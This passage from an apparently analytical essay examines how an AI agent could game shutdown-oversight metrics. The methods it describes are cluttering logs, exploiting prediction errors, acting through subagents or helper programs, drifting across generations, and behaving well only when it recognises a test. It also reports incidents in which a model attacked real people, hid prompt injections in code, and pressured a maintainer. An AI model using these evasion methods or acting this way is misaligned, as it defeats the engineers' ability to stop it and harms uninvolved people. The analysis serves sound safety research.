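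Designers can look for this by counting how often each policy ends up in each kind of situation. If 5% of the reference's runs have cluttered logs and 60% of the agent's do, someone should find out why. But the overall rate can be misleading. Suppose a tenth of runs are flawed, and the agent clutters the logs in all of those but matches the reference in the rest. Its overall rate is then only 14.5%. Designers therefore need separate counts for flawed and sound runs.

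They can also add a second comparison that starts at the beginning of the night, so that the reference policy works with its own logs. This would reveal the fall in the stop rate. Planting a flaw that neither policy can repair would help keep good work from counting against the agent. A simpler precaution is to have a separate program keep the test log and to deny the agent write access to it.

### Exploiting errors in the prediction

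Designers can't run the reference policy in every situation, so they may train a model to predict how often the engineer would have stopped that policy. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Suppose also that the agent has 20 equally good ways to do its job, and training favours the one that scores best.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 20 predictions will be about 9 points too low on average. If the true stop rate is 30%, the model would predict about 21%, and the agent could reduce its own stop rate to that level without any measured influence. With 100 options, the error grows to about 12.5 points. A more capable agent can find more ways to do the job, so it can exploit the same prediction model more.

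To detect this, designers can run the real reference in a random sample of the situations the agent chose. If the predictions are accurate elsewhere but consistently too low in those situations, training has led the agent to situations where the model is wrong. Designers can then retrain the model on the new cases.

Another option is to score the agent against the upper end of the prediction's margin of error. The agent then gains nothing by seeking out situations where the prediction is uncertain. But this also penalizes an honest agent whenever it faces something unfamiliar, such as the payment system's first night with a new currency.

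### Acting through another program

An agent can also match the reference perfectly while a second system influences the overseer on its behalf. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how this defeats several penalties for side effects.

In Armstrong's grid world, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It incurs a penalty if its own ability to get a red button pressed differs from what it would have been had the robot done nothing at that step. The robot can also assemble a second robot, the subagent, from parts lying nearby. It escapes the penalty like this:

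1. It builds the subagent without legs. Its own route to the red button stays the same, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever it likes.
3. It attaches the legs. The subagent can't help or hinder it during the two idle turns, so there is still no penalty.
4. It does nothing from then on. This matches the baseline exactly, so the penalty is zero at every step, while the subagent acts without any restriction.

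The coding agent could do something similar when the template script is its reference. At one in the morning, it sets up a separate program that sends the engineer cheerful summaries. At three, it writes the same report the script would have written. If the summaries cut the stop rate from 30% to 12% whichever policy writes the report, the comparison at three gives 12% for both, so the measured added influence is zero. Experimenters could detect this by switching the program off, which would return the stop rate to 30%.

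Looking further ahead doesn't always prevent gaming. Some penalties compare what would happen over the next several steps if the agent followed a particular policy. The subagent can behave well while the agent follows that policy and act freely once the agent departs from it. Armstrong found that this trick fails if the baseline and the look-ahead use the same policy, because the subagent then can't tell the hypothetical case from the real one.

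Even then, the remaining limits are weaker. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong explains that a ban on the agent gaining the power to do something becomes a ban on the subagent actually doing it. For shutdown, a rule against gaining the ability to block a stop order could become a rule only against blocking one.

Penalising the creation of subagents would be difficult. Armstrong replied to a suggestion of this kind that it would require a general definition of a subagent, which is "a very tricky unsolved problem" and perhaps an unsolvable one. A subagent doesn't need to be intelligent, and in one version of the example it is a rolling boulder. The agent can also game the comparison without a subagent by restricting its own future actions. For instance, a robot that disables its ability to turn can walk straight past the red button without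 ever gaining the power to press it.

These results concern penalties on what an agent is able to do. Added influence instead measures what the overseer decides. A comparison that starts before the agent has created anything therefore includes a helper's effect, even if nobody identifies the helper. The comparison would still miss a program that waits until the trial is over. Designers can limit which programs the agent may leave running, but this makes the agent less useful, because scheduled jobs are a normal part of maintaining software.

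Agents already act through other systems. In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in an exercise with live internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent published its account credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them, and later left them written instructions for coordinating. Another hid instructions in a code submission to hijack any AI coding assistant that reviewed it. These agents were trying to complete a task, not avoid shutdown, but an agent that wanted to influence an engineer indirectly could use the same methods.

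### Choosing a lenient reference

A one-sided comparison is easier to pass when engineers rarely stop the reference policy, so a developer who wants the agent to pass has reason to choose a reference with a low stop rate. Even if all the candidate references are equally good, one can have a low stop rate by chance.

Suppose there are five candidate reference policies, and engineers would stop each of them in 30% of flawed runs. The developer tests each on 100 runs, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The lowest of the five measured stop rates will be about 5 points too low on average, and there is a 59% chance that at least one will be 25% or less. If the developer picks a candidate measured at 25%, an agent with a stop rate of 21% appears to have an added influence of −4 points and passes with a tolerance of 5, although its real added influence is −9 points.

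The error shrinks to under 2 points with 1,000 runs per candidate and grows to almost 9 points with 20 candidates and 100 runs each. A base model offers almost unlimited candidates, because every prompt defines a different reference policy.

Testing the chosen candidate again on new runs removes this error, since its new reading will average 30%. But a second test doesn't help if the candidates' true stop rates differ. If those rates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and the developer chooses the candidate with the lowest, the second test will confirm that its rate is 20%. An outsider could notice the problem only if the developer also published the results for the rejected candidates.

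A company has similar freedom in choosing the tolerance. Lindner and colleagues describe how designers often start with a strong penalty for side effects and weaken it until the agent does what they want. They warn that a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. A company that stops loosening the tolerance as soon as the agent becomes useful may therefore already have passed the safe range.

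### Drift from one generation to the next

Companies often replace their AI systems, and each new one may become the reference policy for the next. Suppose engineers stop the original agent in 60% of flawed runs, and each new generation's added influence lowers that rate by 2 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, every generation passes, but after ten generations the stop rate is 40%. If each generation lowered the rate by the full 5 points, it would fall to 10%.

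Like a baseline that restarts at every step, re-basing ignores whatever happened before the last restart. It also makes the drift hard to see. With 100 runs for each policy, the margin of error at these rates is about 14 points, so nobody could distinguish a 2-point fall from chance. The same test would reveal the 20-point gap between the tenth generation and the original.

The company can guard against this by keeping the original as a second comparison and limiting the total change from it. With a total limit of 10 points, the fifth generation would just pass and the sixth would fail. In practice, random variation would make this cutoff imprecise unless the company used many more runs.

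### When the model recognises a test

Tests of a reference policy are useful only if the policy behaves the same way in real work. Suppose last year's agent can tell when it is being tested and reports flaws carefully only then. Engineers stop it in 55 of 100 flawed test runs, close to the 60 they would stop after reading a neutral log, so the company accepts it as the reference. On real nights with similar flaws, they stop it only 30% of the time.

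The new agent can also recognise tests. Engineers stop it in 55% of flawed test runs but only 12% of flawed real runs. Its measured added influence is zero, but its real added influence is −18 percentage points compared with how the reference actually behaves and −43 compared with the behaviour the company approved. A template script's inability to recognise tests is a good reason to use one as the reference, but it doesn't prevent the new agent from recognising them.

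UK AISI's study of the July incident, published in October 2026, shows how hard it is to rule this out. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated exercises to see whether eight models would attack outsiders in this way. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts to reach it.

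| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason models gave for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |
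| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as people intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than better recognition of tests.

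GPT-5.5, in the last row of the table, may be a poor reference despite its perfect score, which it got mainly because it found the attacks impractical. If an agent brought about a situation where an attack was easier, GPT-5.5 might attack too, and the agent's attack would then count as normal.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more often because it thought nobody real was involved, in which case the 32% attack rate overstates how often it would attack outside a test. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. If a reference policy looks worse in tests than it is, there is a different danger, because the agent then has a lower standard to meet.

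A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether the model recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Suspicion may also be most common in tests about shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, with peaks in scenarios about resisting shutdown.

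Asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is acceptable, is no better, so designers have to run a reference policy to learn what it would do. In another experiment, the researchers returned Mythos 5 to the point in the incident just before it submitted the malicious code. They added facts to its summary of earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even with 16 it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25. Several other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

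More realistic tests are a partial remedy, and some already exist. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use. Biyani and colleagues had two language models estimate how likely each of their shutdown tests was to be an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 or higher for tests built from standard coding tasks, but 0.79 for tests that replayed real developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for records of real use.

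A company can also check real work by picking nights at random and, once they are over, comparing each report with the full record. If an agent leaves out failures in 2% of test runs and 15% of real ones, the tests aren't representative, whether or not the cause is that the agent recognizes them. These checks come too late to prevent harm on the nights they cover, and they take a lot of time.

### What the safeguards cost, and where people have tried them

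Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards with a reference policy for shutdown, but people have tried some of them, or similar ones, in other settings.

The easiest safeguard is to set the reference, the tolerance and the test plan before anyone sees the new agent's results. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. Similarly, the UN regulation on lane keeping uses the same model drivers for every car tested. The drawback is that designers may discover a fault in the reference only after setting it, such as a template that prints "0 failed" when the tests never ran. They could then correct it and report the agent's result against both versions. Setting the reference in advance stops the developer from picking a lenient one to suit the results, but it doesn't stop an agent from learning where that reference behaves badly.

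Keeping the original as a second comparison means keeping an old system running, perhaps years after the company would otherwise have retired it. The engineers change over that time, so the company has to retest the original with its current staff instead of relying on old stop rates. The closest example that has been tried is the recommender simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which used people's original preferences as one of its standards. Comparing against the original could also preserve the original's bad behavior, particularly if the comparison is two-sided.

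A company could also use several references and require the agent to pass against the strictest. Suppose engineers stop three references in 30%, 40% and 55% of flawed runs. With a one-sided tolerance of 5 points, the agent's stop rate must be at least 50%, and adding a lenient reference wouldn't help it pass. But an honest agent would fail if one reference had a high stop rate only because its reports were confusing. The highest of several measured stop rates also tends to be too high by chance. In a two-sided comparison, it may be impossible to pass against every reference. A reference at 30% allows 25% to 35%, one at 55% allows 50% to 60%, and no agent can be in both ranges.

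The recommender experiments also combined several standards, but they added the scores, so a good result on one could make up for a bad result on another. Applying the strictest of several standards prevents this, but it still offers little protection if all the references share a fault, as three models trained from the same base model might.

An absolute floor on how often engineers stop flawed runs doesn't depend on any reference. For example, the test might require them to stop at least 50% of runs with a serious planted flaw. It should also set a ceiling for sound runs, perhaps 15%, or an agent could pass by alarming the engineers every night. The floor would catch the agent that clutters its logs, the helper program that sends cheerful summaries, and the slow drift over ten generations, as long as the test includes those effects and the stop rate for flawed runs falls below 50%.

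Checking the floor takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 50%, engineers would have to stop at least 59 of 100 flawed runs. An honest agent with a true rate of 60% would fail that test about 38% of the time. With 400 runs, it would fail less than 1% of the time. The floor also covers only clear cases, because people have to agree that each planted flaw justifies a stop. An agent that recognises the planted flaws can pass without being honest in real work. Existing shutdown tests such as ShutdownMod use an absolute standard only for obedience.

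Finally, outsiders could choose the reference policy. They have less reason to want the agent to pass, but they also know less about the agent's work and need access to confidential code and logs. If the company can choose the outsiders, it can look for lenient ones. Outside review of AI incidents has already begun. Anthropic signed an agreement that gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate a group of earlier incidents, and UK AISI is sharing its July transcripts with METR. In both cases METR's job is to examine what happened, not to set a standard in advance. Outsiders who chose a reference policy would need access much earlier, and they would need the test results for every candidate the company had considered.
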